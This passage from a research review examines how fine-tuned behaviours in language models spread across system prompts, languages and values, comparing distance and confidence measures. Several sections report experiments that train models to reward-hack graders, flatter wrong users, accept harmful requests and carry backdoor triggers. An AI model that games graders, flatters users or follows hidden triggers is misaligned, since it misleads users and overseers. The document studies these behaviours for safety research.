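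Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, used reviews from 23 domains, made up of 21 Amazon product categories, Yelp businesses and IMDB films. They trained a sentiment classifier on each domain, tested it on that domain and on the other 22, and recorded the drop in accuracy for each of the 506 pairs of source and target domains. For each pair they also computed several measures of the shift between domains, using the target's text but not its labels.

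A developer needs labelled data from a few other domains to convert a distance into a predicted drop in accuracy. Suppose a classifier loses 4 points of accuracy on a domain at distance 0.6 and 8 points on one at distance 0.8. A straight line through these two results predicts a loss of 6 points at distance 0.7. Elsahar and Gallé fitted such lines and used them to predict the drop on a domain they had left out. The relationship between distance and drop varied with the source domain, so they did not report one overall correlation.

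They ran the same test on 56 pairs of domains for part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on). The table shows the average error of the predicted drops, in percentage points.

| Basis of the prediction | Sentiment | Part-of-speech tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop on the other domains | 5.20 | 1.06 |
| Proxy A-distance, computed from the text | 2.51 | 1.24 |
| Proxy A-distance, computed from the trained model's last layer | 2.15 | 0.89 |
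| Fall in the model's average confidence | 2.85 | 0.89 |

For sentiment, the proxy A-distance, which reflects how easily a classifier can tell two domains apart, roughly halved the error in predicting the drop in accuracy. It worked best when computed on the trained model's own representations. For tagging, the text-based version did worse than predicting the average drop, although the paper describes all its measures as significant improvements. There was also little room for improvement, because predicting the average was already off by only about one point.

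### Different distances do best on different language tasks

In *Domain Divergences*, Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) compared 12 distance measures on 130 pairs of domains. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, for part-of-speech tagging, sentiment analysis, and finding the names of people, places and organisations. The table shows how strongly seven of the measures correlated with the drop in performance.

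| Distance | Tagging | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (one of four kernels) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Wasserstein | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Difference between covariances | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Rényi divergence of word frequencies | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

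No measure was best on all three tasks. The most consistent were the proxy A-distance and the comparisons of word frequencies, which don't use a neural network. In a straight-line fit, the best measure for tagging would account for only about 23% of the variation in the accuracy drop, and the best for sentiment about 51%.

Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues found cosine distance, the usual choice in work on spread, nearly useless for two of the tasks, and they call it unreliable. However, they computed it between individual texts, while Zhao and colleagues compare the average representations of whole contexts. The result is a reason to test cosine distance against alternatives, but it does not show that the averaged version fails.

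Their performance figures show another difference that no symmetric distance can capture. A model trained to find names in the CoNLL news articles scored 0.90 on that dataset and 0.37 on tweets, a loss of 0.53. A model trained on the tweets scored 0.50 on tweets and 0.66 on the news articles, a gain of 0.16. Names in these tweets are harder to find, whichever dataset the model learned from.

The more recent *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) tested only whether domains could be ranked correctly by accuracy. It used tweets from 15 American cities, which classifiers labelled as offensive or not, and reviews from 15 Amazon categories. The average Spearman correlation between a "semantic drift" score and true accuracy was 0.04 for cities and 0.30 for product categories. This is weak evidence against distances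 in general, because the score, as the paper defines it, compares the wording of labels rather than the inputs.

Rammouz and colleagues also gave language models examples of a classifier's correct and incorrect answers and asked them to judge new ones. Gemma-3-12B did best for cities, with a correlation of 0.64, but its correlation for product categories was −0.02. This is partly because accuracy varied less between product categories, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points against 2.8 for cities. When the researchers artificially widened the differences in accuracy, correlations rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The correlation therefore depends on the choice of domains as well as the quality of the predictor.

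### Distances against the model's own confidence

An image classifier gives each possible label a probability, and the highest probability is its confidence. If the probabilities were perfectly calibrated, average confidence would equal accuracy, so accuracy could be measured without labels. But neural networks are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory, Shankar and colleagues therefore predicted the drop in accuracy from the difference of confidences, which is average confidence on familiar data minus average confidence on the new data.

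Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 75% and an average confidence of 82% on familiar images, and its average confidence falls to 62% on new ones. Average confidence alone predicts an accuracy of 62%. The difference of confidences is 20 points, and subtracting it from the original accuracy gives a prediction of 55%, on the assumption that the model is as overconfident on the new images as on the familiar ones. In the full method, a fitted line converts the difference into a predicted drop, as in Elsahar and Gallé's work.

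Guillory and colleagues tested this on networks trained on ImageNet. They fitted the lines on synthetic shifts, such as blurred or noisy photographs, and predicted accuracy on natural shifts, such as video frames, sketches and newly collected photographs. Assuming no change in accuracy gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Using average confidence reduced the error to 9.2, and using the difference of confidences reduced it to 5.0. Maximum mean discrepancy, the best of the distributional distances, had an error of 10. The proxy A-distance did not significantly improve on assuming no change.

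The distances did much better when the test shifts were also synthetic. On those shifts, Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of representations, tied with the difference of confidences at 3.9 points. A distance that predicts well on shifts like those used to fit the line can therefore fail on other kinds of shift.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text. It examines how much a language model gains from seeing specialised data during pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. In a controlled experiment that varied the overlap between Japanese text and the general training data, every similarity measure correlated with this gain at above 0.85 in absolute value. But across music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, the measures differed on which was closest to the general data. Only the model's loss after fine-tuning ranked the three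 correctly, which a random ranking would do one time in six.

Confidence has an advantage over distance because it changes only when the classifier's output changes. It works less well on inputs where the model is confidently wrong. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong. On these, predictions of accuracy from the difference of confidences were off by 38.9 points, or 29.3 when Guillory and colleagues fitted the line on natural shifts.

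The difference of confidences is now mainly a baseline. One of its successors, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of familiar inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on them. The share of new inputs above the same cut-off is then the estimate of accuracy on the new inputs. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares the two methods on a cardiac dataset, using synthetic shifts and test sets with only the two rarest classes. The difference of confidences had an average error of 14.4, against 3.2 for average thresholded confidence. Handling each class separately reduced the error of the difference of confidences to 5.1 and barely changed that of average thresholded confidence.

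Confidence-based prediction is useful when correct labels are expensive. It offers less help with spread, because it requires the fine-tuned model.

### Transfer between languages

In *Similarity All The Way Up*, Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026) asked whether models that represent related languages in similar ways also generalize better across languages. They used 12 models from the BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, mT5 and Pythia families and 7,500 sentences in each of 38 Indo-European languages. For every pair of languages, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of each model's activations, averaged over layers. They used these distances to group the languages into a tree, which they compared with a reference tree based on related words for 170 concepts.

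For eight of the models, they correlated this match with accuracy on XNLI, which tests how well a model can judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another in languages it was not fine-tuned on. Spearman's coefficient was 0.81 and 0.79 for two measures of the tree's overall structure. For a stricter measure, which requires exactly the same local groupings, it was 0.38 and not statistically significant.

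With eight models, a correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96. Training data could also explain much of the correlation, since the multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa matched the reference tree better than the mainly English ones and would be expected to do better on XNLI anyway. Most importantly, the study compares models rather than pairs of languages, so it does not show that fine-tuning a given model in German helps more with Dutch than with Hindi. Predicting spread requires comparisons of that kind.

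Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, compared pairs of languages using in-context learning rather than fine-tuning. Each prompt contained four worked examples in one language and a question in another, and the model's weights stayed the same. They tested six models with up to four billion parameters on seven tasks. Linguistic similarity, such as shared ancestry or grammar, had little or no consistent correlation with performance, though earlier studies had found it important for fine-tuning. Similarity between the model's last-layer representations of the two languages correlated much more strongly with performance, although the strength varied by task and model.

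Some of that correlation may reflect how well the model knows the language of the questions, because the researchers measured performance rather than the improvement due to the examples. Results also depended on which language was used for the questions and which for the examples. English, Spanish, German and Italian gave strong results as question languages but were among the weakest example languages, while Thai, Telugu and Bengali showed the reverse. Across languages, results in the two roles had a correlation of −0.93.

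Other recent work does find an effect of linguistic similarity. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that models' syntactic mechanisms transfer better between grammatically similar languages, for every construction it tested. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025) covered 263 languages and three tasks, and found that the effect depends on the task, how the model represents its input and how similarity is defined.

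### Why distances fail

Two domains can differ in ways that are irrelevant to the task. Elsahar and Gallé showed this by adding one tag to the start of every source review and another to the start of every target review. The tags are unrelated to sentiment, but they make the domains trivial to tell apart. The text-based proxy A-distance therefore took its maximum value for every pair, so the fitted line could only predict the average drop. Its error was 4.35 points, the same as the baseline's, while the confidence measure had an error of 2.88.

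A system prompt resembles such a tag, so a large distance between two prompts does not mean that a behaviour will stay in one of them. In Elsahar and Gallé's experiment, the last layer of deeper networks was less sensitive to the tag, so distances computed there became informative again. But those networks had already learned the task, whereas a forecaster working before fine-tuning has to guess which differences the trained model will ignore. One way to guess is Zhang and colleagues' method, which uses worked examples to predict which features will change. It has some basis in how fine-tuning works, because they found that the 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change after training on mathematics.

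A distance between inputs also cannot detect a change in the correct answers. Elsahar and Gallé labelled Amazon reviews with one to three stars as negative and the rest as positive. Rammouz and colleagues also used Amazon reviews but labelled a third of their sample neutral. A classifier trained on the two-label scheme would get every neutral review wrong, so its accuracy under the three-label scheme could not exceed 67%, even if the distance between the two sets of texts were zero. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues assume covariate shift, which rules out such changes, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly make the same assumption. This limitation matters less for predicting where a behaviour will spread, because spread does not depend on which answers are correct.

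Finally, the result depends on which network supplies the representations. *RADAR* (Cadet, Nowak and Chin, 2026) tested whether distances could predict which domains would improve a classifier when added to its training data. It compared each measure with a baseline, the Euclidean distance between the domains' average representations. On OfficeHome, a set of images of everyday objects, a fast version of the optimal transport dataset distance did worse than the baseline by 0.11 in Spearman correlation when the representations came from the vision model CLIP, but better by 0.25 when they came from another vision model, DINOv3. The images were the same, but the classifiers also used these representations, so the gains to be predicted may have changed too.

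Cadet and colleagues propose a measure that tracks how representations move from layer to layer. It was the best of eight measures in six of ten settings, but in one of those six, Amazon reviews with the text model EmbeddingGemma, the plain distance between averages did better than all eight.

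## Fine-tuning experiments across system prompts

Changing the system prompt while keeping the training examples and test questions the same makes it easier to see how context affects spread. Zhao and colleagues used this design to find out why some fine-tuned behaviours appear only under the prompt used in training while others appear under every prompt. They expected the answer to depend on the default persona, the model's ordinary assistant character.

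They explain this with the persona hierarchy model, in which the default persona influences a model's behaviour under every system prompt and each prompt adds a local persona. If the training prompt elicits a character close to the default, fine-tuning changes the default persona and the behaviour spreads. The behaviour stays narrow when the character is distant, because fine-tuning then mostly changes the local persona.

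This idea came from a preliminary experiment. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B without a system prompt to accept harmful requests raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt telling the fine-tuned model to refuse such requests lowered the rate only to 26.2%. The original model accepted 76.1% of harmful requests when a system prompt told it to accept everything. Both instructions had large effects, but neither fully overrode the model's default behaviour.

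### The experiment

Zhao and colleagues' main experiment covered four behaviours:

- **Goblin mentions.** Every training answer contains the word "goblin", whatever the request.
- **Concise reasoning.** The training answers are short, correct solutions to mathematics problems.
- **Sycophancy.** In the training examples, a user proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model praises the answer. In the test the user is wrong, and the measure is how often the model agrees anyway.
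- **Reward hacking.** The training answers exploit the way a task is graded instead of solving it. In the test, a program counts as a hack if it passes the test cases shown in the question but fails hidden ones.

For each behaviour, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model under each of 15 system prompts. They did this for both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, producing 120 fine-tuned models. Most of the prompts describe a character, such as a helpful assistant, a merchant, an angel, or a playful and nerdy mentor like the one in OpenAI's goblin case, and one is a string of random tokens.

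They then tested every model under its own training prompt and under the others. Narrowness is the gap between the behaviour's rate under the training prompt and its average rate under the other prompts, excluding any that explicitly ask for the behaviour. For concise reasoning, narrowness is the percentage by which answers are shorter under the training prompt.

The predictor is the distance between a training prompt *s* and the default, in which the system message is absent:

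*d*(*s*, default) = average over layers ℓ of [1 − cos(μ_ℓ(*s*), μ_ℓ(default))]

Here μ_ℓ(*s*) is the prompt's mean activation vector on web text at layer ℓ of the original model. The average covers layers 11 to 19 of 36 in Qwen and 6 to 14 of 32 in Llama.

Zhao and colleagues supported the choice of middle layers with a separate test on a Qwen model trained to hack rewards. Replacing its activations with the original model's reduced the hacking only when they did so in roughly those layers.

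### How well distance predicted narrowness

Behaviours learned under prompts more distant from the default persona tended to be narrower. (The paper's abstract states the opposite, which contradicts its results.) The table gives the correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours.

| Model | Mean Pearson correlation | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.72 | 0.60 |
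| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The amount of spread differed greatly between experiments. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. In another experiment, the corresponding rates, averaged over three different training prompts, were 63.8% and 0.4%.

A permutation test, which shuffles the data to estimate what chance would produce, gave *p* < 0.0001 for both models. The relationship is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its strength is uncertain. With 15 prompts, a single correlation of 0.59 is compatible with a true value from about 0.11 to 0.85. Averaging over four behaviours reduces this uncertainty less than averaging four independent results would, because the distance depends only on the prompt and the original model, so all four behaviours share the same 15 distances.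 If one prompt is narrow for some unrelated reason, it can affect all four correlations in the average.

In both models, the Pearson correlation is higher than the Spearman correlation, so a few extreme prompts, perhaps including the random string, may account for much of the linear relationship. Zhao and colleagues plot the four behaviours separately but report only the average correlations, and they note that the correlation's strength varies between datasets. They also don't compare distance with simpler predictors, such as prompt length. "You are a helpful assistant" is the shortest prompt on their list and is presumably among the closest to the default, so the effects of length and distance may be hard to separate.

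Distance alone also cannot predict how narrow a particular behaviour will be. The playful-mentor prompt was 0.0221 from the default, but narrowness under it was 61.9 points for goblins, 26.0 for sycophancy and 18.5 for reward hacking. The correlations do not reflect these differences, because each one compares prompts within a single behaviour.

### Which tokens the behaviour depends on

Zhao and colleagues used activation patching to see where a learned behaviour depends on the prompt. The input to a chat model contains the system prompt, then the user's message, then a short header that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model under its training prompt and replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model, either at the system prompt (together with the tokens that open the user's turn) or at the assistant header. If the behaviour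 became less common, the replaced activations had contributed to it.

In narrow goblin models, patching the system prompt removed much of the behaviour, while patching the header removed little. The broad model trained under the helpful-assistant prompt showed the reverse. For both goblins and reward hacking, narrower models depended more on the system prompt and less on the header. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the header, which is the same in every context, may carry the influence of the default persona.

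Part of this result would hold even without a hierarchy of personas. A behaviour that appears only under one system prompt must depend on that prompt, so patching the prompt should weaken it. The header's activations also vary with the system prompt, even though its wording is fixed, because the model computes them after reading the prompt. The patching results therefore fit the persona hierarchy model but do not show that the header contains a single shared persona.

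### Moving a prompt closer to the default

The correlation could come from some other property of the prompts, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. In an alignment stage, they fine-tuned the model under one prompt to reproduce the responses it would give without a system prompt, using 8,000 web texts. They then trained the target behaviour under the same prompt. The alignment stage reduced narrowness in all nine conditions they tested. For reward hacking, narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 under the playful-mentor prompt and from 34.6 to 2.0 under a prompt describing a competitive character.

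They also aligned the playful mentor with other characters. As a control, they aligned two unrelated prompts with each other. In every case, they then trained the behaviour under the playful-mentor prompt.

| First-stage alignment | Distance to default | Goblin narrowness | Sycophancy narrowness | Reward-hacking narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor with default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
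| Mentor with amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor with angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor with competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo with amnesiac (control) | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |

For all three behaviours, the smallest distance goes with the lowest narrowness, but the order of the three intermediate distances never matches the order of their narrowness values. For goblins, the competitor has the largest distance of the three but the lowest narrowness. Across all six rows, the Spearman correlation is between 0.77 and 0.89, mainly because the rows with the most extreme distances rank roughly where they should in narrowness.

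The control hardly affected the distance, yet sycophancy narrowness fell by 9.1 points and reward-hacking narrowness rose by 7.5, so narrowness can change by this much for other reasons. Both changes are larger than any difference between the three intermediate rows, and the failure to order those rows may therefore be partly noise.

The goblin results are harder to explain. Alignment with the default removed 94% of the distance, but narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, possibly because both the alignment and the distance measurement used web text, whereas the goblin examples were answers to users' requests. The model may have learned to treat the two prompts alike on web text but not in conversation.

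Besides changing the distance, the intervention trains the model to respond the same way with and without a system prompt, which teaches it to ignore that prompt. This should make later training under the prompt spread more widely even if no default persona exists. The intermediate rows are somewhat better evidence, because aligning the mentor with an angel reduced narrowness for all three behaviours without teaching the model to ignore system prompts.

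A second intervention trained a model on one behaviour without a system prompt, then on the same behaviour or a different one under a system prompt. When both stages taught goblin mentions, narrowness was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. Much of this drop comes from the first stage, after which the model already mentioned goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts. The second stage raised that rate to 68.0%, whereas the same training on a fresh model produced a rate of 0.4%.

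Even this contrast depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or log-odds. A rise from 46.4% to 68.0% is about 0.9 in log-odds, and the same change would raise a rate of 0.16% to 0.4%. The first stage may therefore have made the same amount of spread easier to see. The results with different behaviours avoid much of this problem. Training on goblins first reduced the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4 points, although the size of the effect varied between pairs of behaviours.

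### Confining a behaviour to its prompt

If changes to the default persona cause spread, keeping that persona fixed should prevent it. Zhao and colleagues used persona-preserving regularization, which adds a fine-tuning penalty that grows as the model's responses without a system prompt move away from those of the original model. A Qwen model trained with this penalty to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt did so in 61.0% of answers under that prompt but only 4.5% under others. Its narrowness was 56.5 points, compared with 16.6 without the penalty. The distance to the default, measured before training, was the same in both runs.

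The penalty applied only to responses without a system prompt, yet it also protected prompts that the model had not seen in training, as one would expect if the default persona influences every context. But the penalty also contrasts the training prompt, where the model should show the behaviour, with no prompt, where it should not. Mixing the original model's ordinary responses into the training data worked about as well (58.7 points). Clarke and colleagues obtained a similar effect with their modern bird names, without using a theory of personas.

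Zhao and colleagues also tested the penalty on backdoors, behaviours meant to appear only when a trigger is present. They fine-tuned Llama on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, with the trigger as the system prompt, and measured misaligned answers to general questions.

| Trigger | Narrowness without penalty | Narrowness with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A session number | 8.2 | 65.4 |
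| A random deployment code | 11.4 | 56.6 |
| A date in 2031 | 20.5 | 57.4 |
| "You are a homunculus…" | 39.3 | 58.7 |

Without the penalty, the trigger that describes a character produced much narrower behaviour than the other three. A domain divergence based on a simple text classifier would not predict this difference, because the classifier could recognise all four triggers perfectly and the divergence would be at its maximum for each. This fits the idea that the persona a prompt elicits matters more than its wording, though there are only four triggers and Zhao and colleagues do not report their distances from the default.

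In reinforcement learning, the penalty almost entirely prevented the behaviour. Qwen3-4B was trained on programming problems with a grader it could cheat. After ordinary training, it cheated in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the system prompt, including 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% of answers under every prompt, including the training prompt, and its accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try cheating, so training had fewer successful attempts to reward.

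### Is there one default persona?

The persona hierarchy model assumes that a model has a default persona and that other personas share part of it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence for the first assumption in *The Assistant Axis*. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over the responses. They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and analyst, and the roles fell in a very similar order (correlations above 0.92).

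The default assistant lay within 3% of one end of the range along this direction, but well inside the range along the next nine. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default assistant's mean activation and the average over the roles. Pushing activations towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests that relied on role-play, while pushing them the other way made the models more willing to take on other identities.

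Some of this structure exists before a model learns to be an assistant. When Lu and colleagues applied the axis to models that had only been pretrained, helpful human figures, such as therapists and consultants, appeared more often in the models' text. This result fits the proposal in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) that pretraining teaches a model many characters and later training selects and refines one of them.

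A model could have an identifiable default persona without its other personas sharing it. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, tested this second assumption, that the default is part of every other persona, more directly. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of Gemma-3-4B-IT into features, then compared the default assistant with four role-play personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote. At layer 17, the assistant shared 44 of the selected features with the role-play personas but only seven with the stories. Features that made the model behave more like an assistant were also active in the role-play personas. At layer 17, these features were weaker in the role-play personas than in the assistant and absent from the story characters. Only five such features were found at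 that layer, so this is modest support for a shared core.

Preferences also seem to be partly shared across personas. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B would choose as the default assistant. They then applied it while the model played other personas. An evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's but at 0.24 with the probe's predictions. Adding the probe's direction to the activations also changed the choices of all six personas tested. But the probe worked less well on other personas than on the assistant, and they found no clear set of preferences common to all the personas.

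*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) provides evidence against a fixed representation of traits. It extracted vectors for traits such as assertiveness under different personas and found that each trait's representation depended on the persona. These differences were consistent across traits and corresponded to differences in how well the vectors could detect or change behaviour.

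This finding does not directly contradict Zhao and colleagues' correlations, because their distance does not use trait vectors, but it complicates the explanation for them. If sycophancy has different representations in the playful mentor and the angel, training it in the mentor may change the angel less than it would if the two shared a single component. The size of the change could then depend on the pair of personas and on the trait, and a single distance to the default cannot represent either.

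The default persona also varies with language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted the Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate extractions in English had a similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili had 0.886, so measurement noise explains only part of the variation. Similarity to the English axis was generally lower for languages with less text on the web, but Chinese was an exception at 0.621. Distances measured on English text may therefore not rank prompts correctly for users who write in Swahili or Chinese.

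A conversation can also move a model away from its default. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations without a system prompt. Models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when helping with code, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover only fixed system prompts, and leave open whether the relationship holds for contexts that a conversation creates.

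### Predicting where a behaviour will appear

Even a perfect forecast of narrowness would not show which prompts a behaviour will spread to. A behaviour that appears in 40% of answers on average across ten other prompts might appear at that rate under all ten, or in 80% of answers under five and none under the rest, with the same narrowness. The distance to the default gives only one number for each training prompt, so it cannot distinguish these cases. Zhao and colleagues measured the behaviour under many combinations of training and evaluation prompts. Their data would allow a test of whether it spreads more between closer prompts, but they do not report one.

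The distance also does not measure direction. Lu and colleagues found that models gave more harmful answers after playing roles farther from the assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon role led to more harmful answers.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows why the evaluation context matters. It fine-tuned the model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people. In half the stories, a helpful character sometimes started talking about bees when told not to do something, and in the other half, a dismissive character did the same with crows. In ordinary conversations, the fine-tuned assistant adopted the helpful character's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. Swapping the animals in a second set of stories ruled out the possibility that bees were easier to learn.

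When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, the dismissive character's habit became the more common one. The training was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the persona being evaluated. In a further experiment, system prompts gave the assistant progressively more of a character's features (sarcasm, a closing sentence in French and answers written as lists). The assistant generally showed that character's habit more often as it shared more of these features.

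*Story Imprinting* defined resemblance by the characters' descriptions, not by activations, so its experiments do not test representational distance. They do show that descriptions can miss similarities that affect which behaviours the model adopts. When two groups of helpful characters differed only in the university on their cups and clothing, GPT-4.1 adopted the elite-university group's habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other group's in 21.7%. A measure based on the model's activations might detect such a similarity. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, for two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, activation similarity between training and evaluation prompts was a better predictor than text similarity of where a suppressed behaviour returned.

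## Fine-tuning experiments across values and character traits

Zhao and colleagues trained one behaviour at a time and varied the system prompt. Other experiments keep the setting fixed and test which other behaviours change along with the trained one. For example, training a model to give honest feedback on poems might also make it more likely to contradict experts. A distance between behaviours might predict such changes better than a distance between contexts, which gives little indication of them.

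### A matrix of trained and measured values

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. The values are quite specific, such as giving honest feedback on creative work even when false praise is tempting, or avoiding moralizing that the user did not ask for.

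The researchers fine-tuned four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. For 49 of the values, they trained each model with two methods, which gave 392 fine-tuned models to compare. The first method was supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 synthetic conversations per value. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO) on 4,000 pairs of responses per value, drawn from public datasets. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and DPO makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one.

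To measure the results, the researchers wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions. In one, a gardener with no time for research demands a yes or no on whether to prune roses before the first frost, so a direct answer conflicts with an honest account of the uncertainty. A language model judged how well each response followed a given value, and averaging these judgements over that value's scenarios gives a score between 0 and 1.

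If *a* is the score for value *B* before training on value *A*, and *a*′ is the score afterwards, the spread from *A* to *B* is

*G*(*A*, *B*) = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the score rises, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls

Suppose training on honest creative feedback raises the score for resisting group pressure from 0.60 to 0.70. The largest possible rise was 0.40, so *G* is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. If the score had instead fallen to 0.45, *G* would be −0.15/0.60 = −0.25, so a fall of 15 points counts as much as a rise of 10 points here. Using simple differences in score instead of *G* would have changed the ranking little in the one matrix that Liu and colleagues checked, where the two measures had a Spearman correlation of 0.97.

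In that matrix, for Qwen-3-8B trained with DPO, the average *G* was 0.33 for the trained value, and the average absolute change in the other values was 0.18. The largest negative change was −0.79. The side effects were thus more than half as large as the intended effect, compared with about a quarter in Hunter and colleagues' experiments on other traits. The design may contribute to this, because each scenario sets two values against each other, so a value can usually gain only if another loses. The scores are best read as changes in priority, and they could hardly show a model improving on all 66 values at once.

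### Five predictors of spread between values

Liu and colleagues represented each value as a vector in five ways and used the cosine similarity between two values' vectors to predict how much training on one value would change the other. All the representations except those based on descriptions used example responses that the base model wrote after a system prompt told it to follow or violate the value.

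- **Embedded descriptions.** A separate text-embedding model turns the value's one-sentence description into a vector.
- **Embedded responses.** The same embedding model processes the example responses, and the vector is the average difference between those that follow the value and those that violate it.
- **Weight differences.** The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on the responses that follow the value and another on those that violate it, then subtract the weights.
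- **Persona vectors.** These are the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets of responses, at one layer.
- **Gradient directions.** For each pair of responses, the researchers compute how the DPO loss changes with the model's activations at that layer, then average over the pairs. Because these gradients are taken with respect to activations rather than weights, their similarity is not the tangent kernel.

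For persona vectors, the researchers chose the layer where adding the vector to the activations was most effective at making the smaller models follow the value. The choice of layer made little difference, since similarities computed at other layers mostly had correlations above 0.9 with those computed at the chosen layer.

Embedded descriptions had a Spearman correlation of only 0.05 with the measured spread. Embedded responses predicted the spread substantially better, even though they came from the same embedding model. Persona vectors and gradient directions were the strongest predictors, with a best correlation of 0.45.

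Two of the values help explain why descriptions failed. One is to answer well-established factual questions confidently and without needless hedging, and the other is to admit uncertainty instead of stating unsupported claims as fact. Their descriptions concern the same subject and would probably get similar vectors, but training a model to hedge less could easily make it worse at admitting uncertainty. Example responses show what a model does when it follows a value, which the description may not show.

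A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variance in ranks (0.45² = 0.20). Suppose a developer compares two possible side effects and predicts that the value more similar to the trained one will rise more. If similarity and the size of the rise are both roughly normally distributed, this prediction is right about 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That might help the developer choose which side effects to test first, but it is not accurate enough to replace the tests.

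The correlation is lower than the 0.60 that Zhao and colleagues found for Qwen3-4B, but Liu and colleagues' task was also harder. They ranked thousands of pairs of values, including many where the spread was negative, whereas Zhao and colleagues ranked 15 prompts within a single behaviour.

### Spread from A to B and from B to A

The matrices contain pairs of values where spread is stronger in one direction than in the other, as the theory of overlapping gradients would suggest. For example, training on *A* might change *B* by 0.40 while training on *B* changes *A* by 0.10. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot reflect this difference.

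To find out how much this limits the predictors, Liu and colleagues compared each matrix with a symmetrized version of itself. In the example, both entries would become 0.25. The correlation between the original and symmetrized matrices ranged from 0.86 to 0.92, and was 0.89 overall. They treat this as the ceiling for any symmetric measure.

The asymmetry is larger than a ceiling of 0.89 suggests. Each entry makes up half of the two-direction average it is compared with, so the correlation is high even when the two directions are uncorrelated. If the correlation between the two directions is *r*, the ceiling is √((1 + *r*)/2), which is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for ranks. With *r* = 0 the ceiling would still be 0.71, and a ceiling of 0.89 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.58. A developer who knows how much *A* changes *B* can therefore predict only moderately well how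 much *B* changes *A*.

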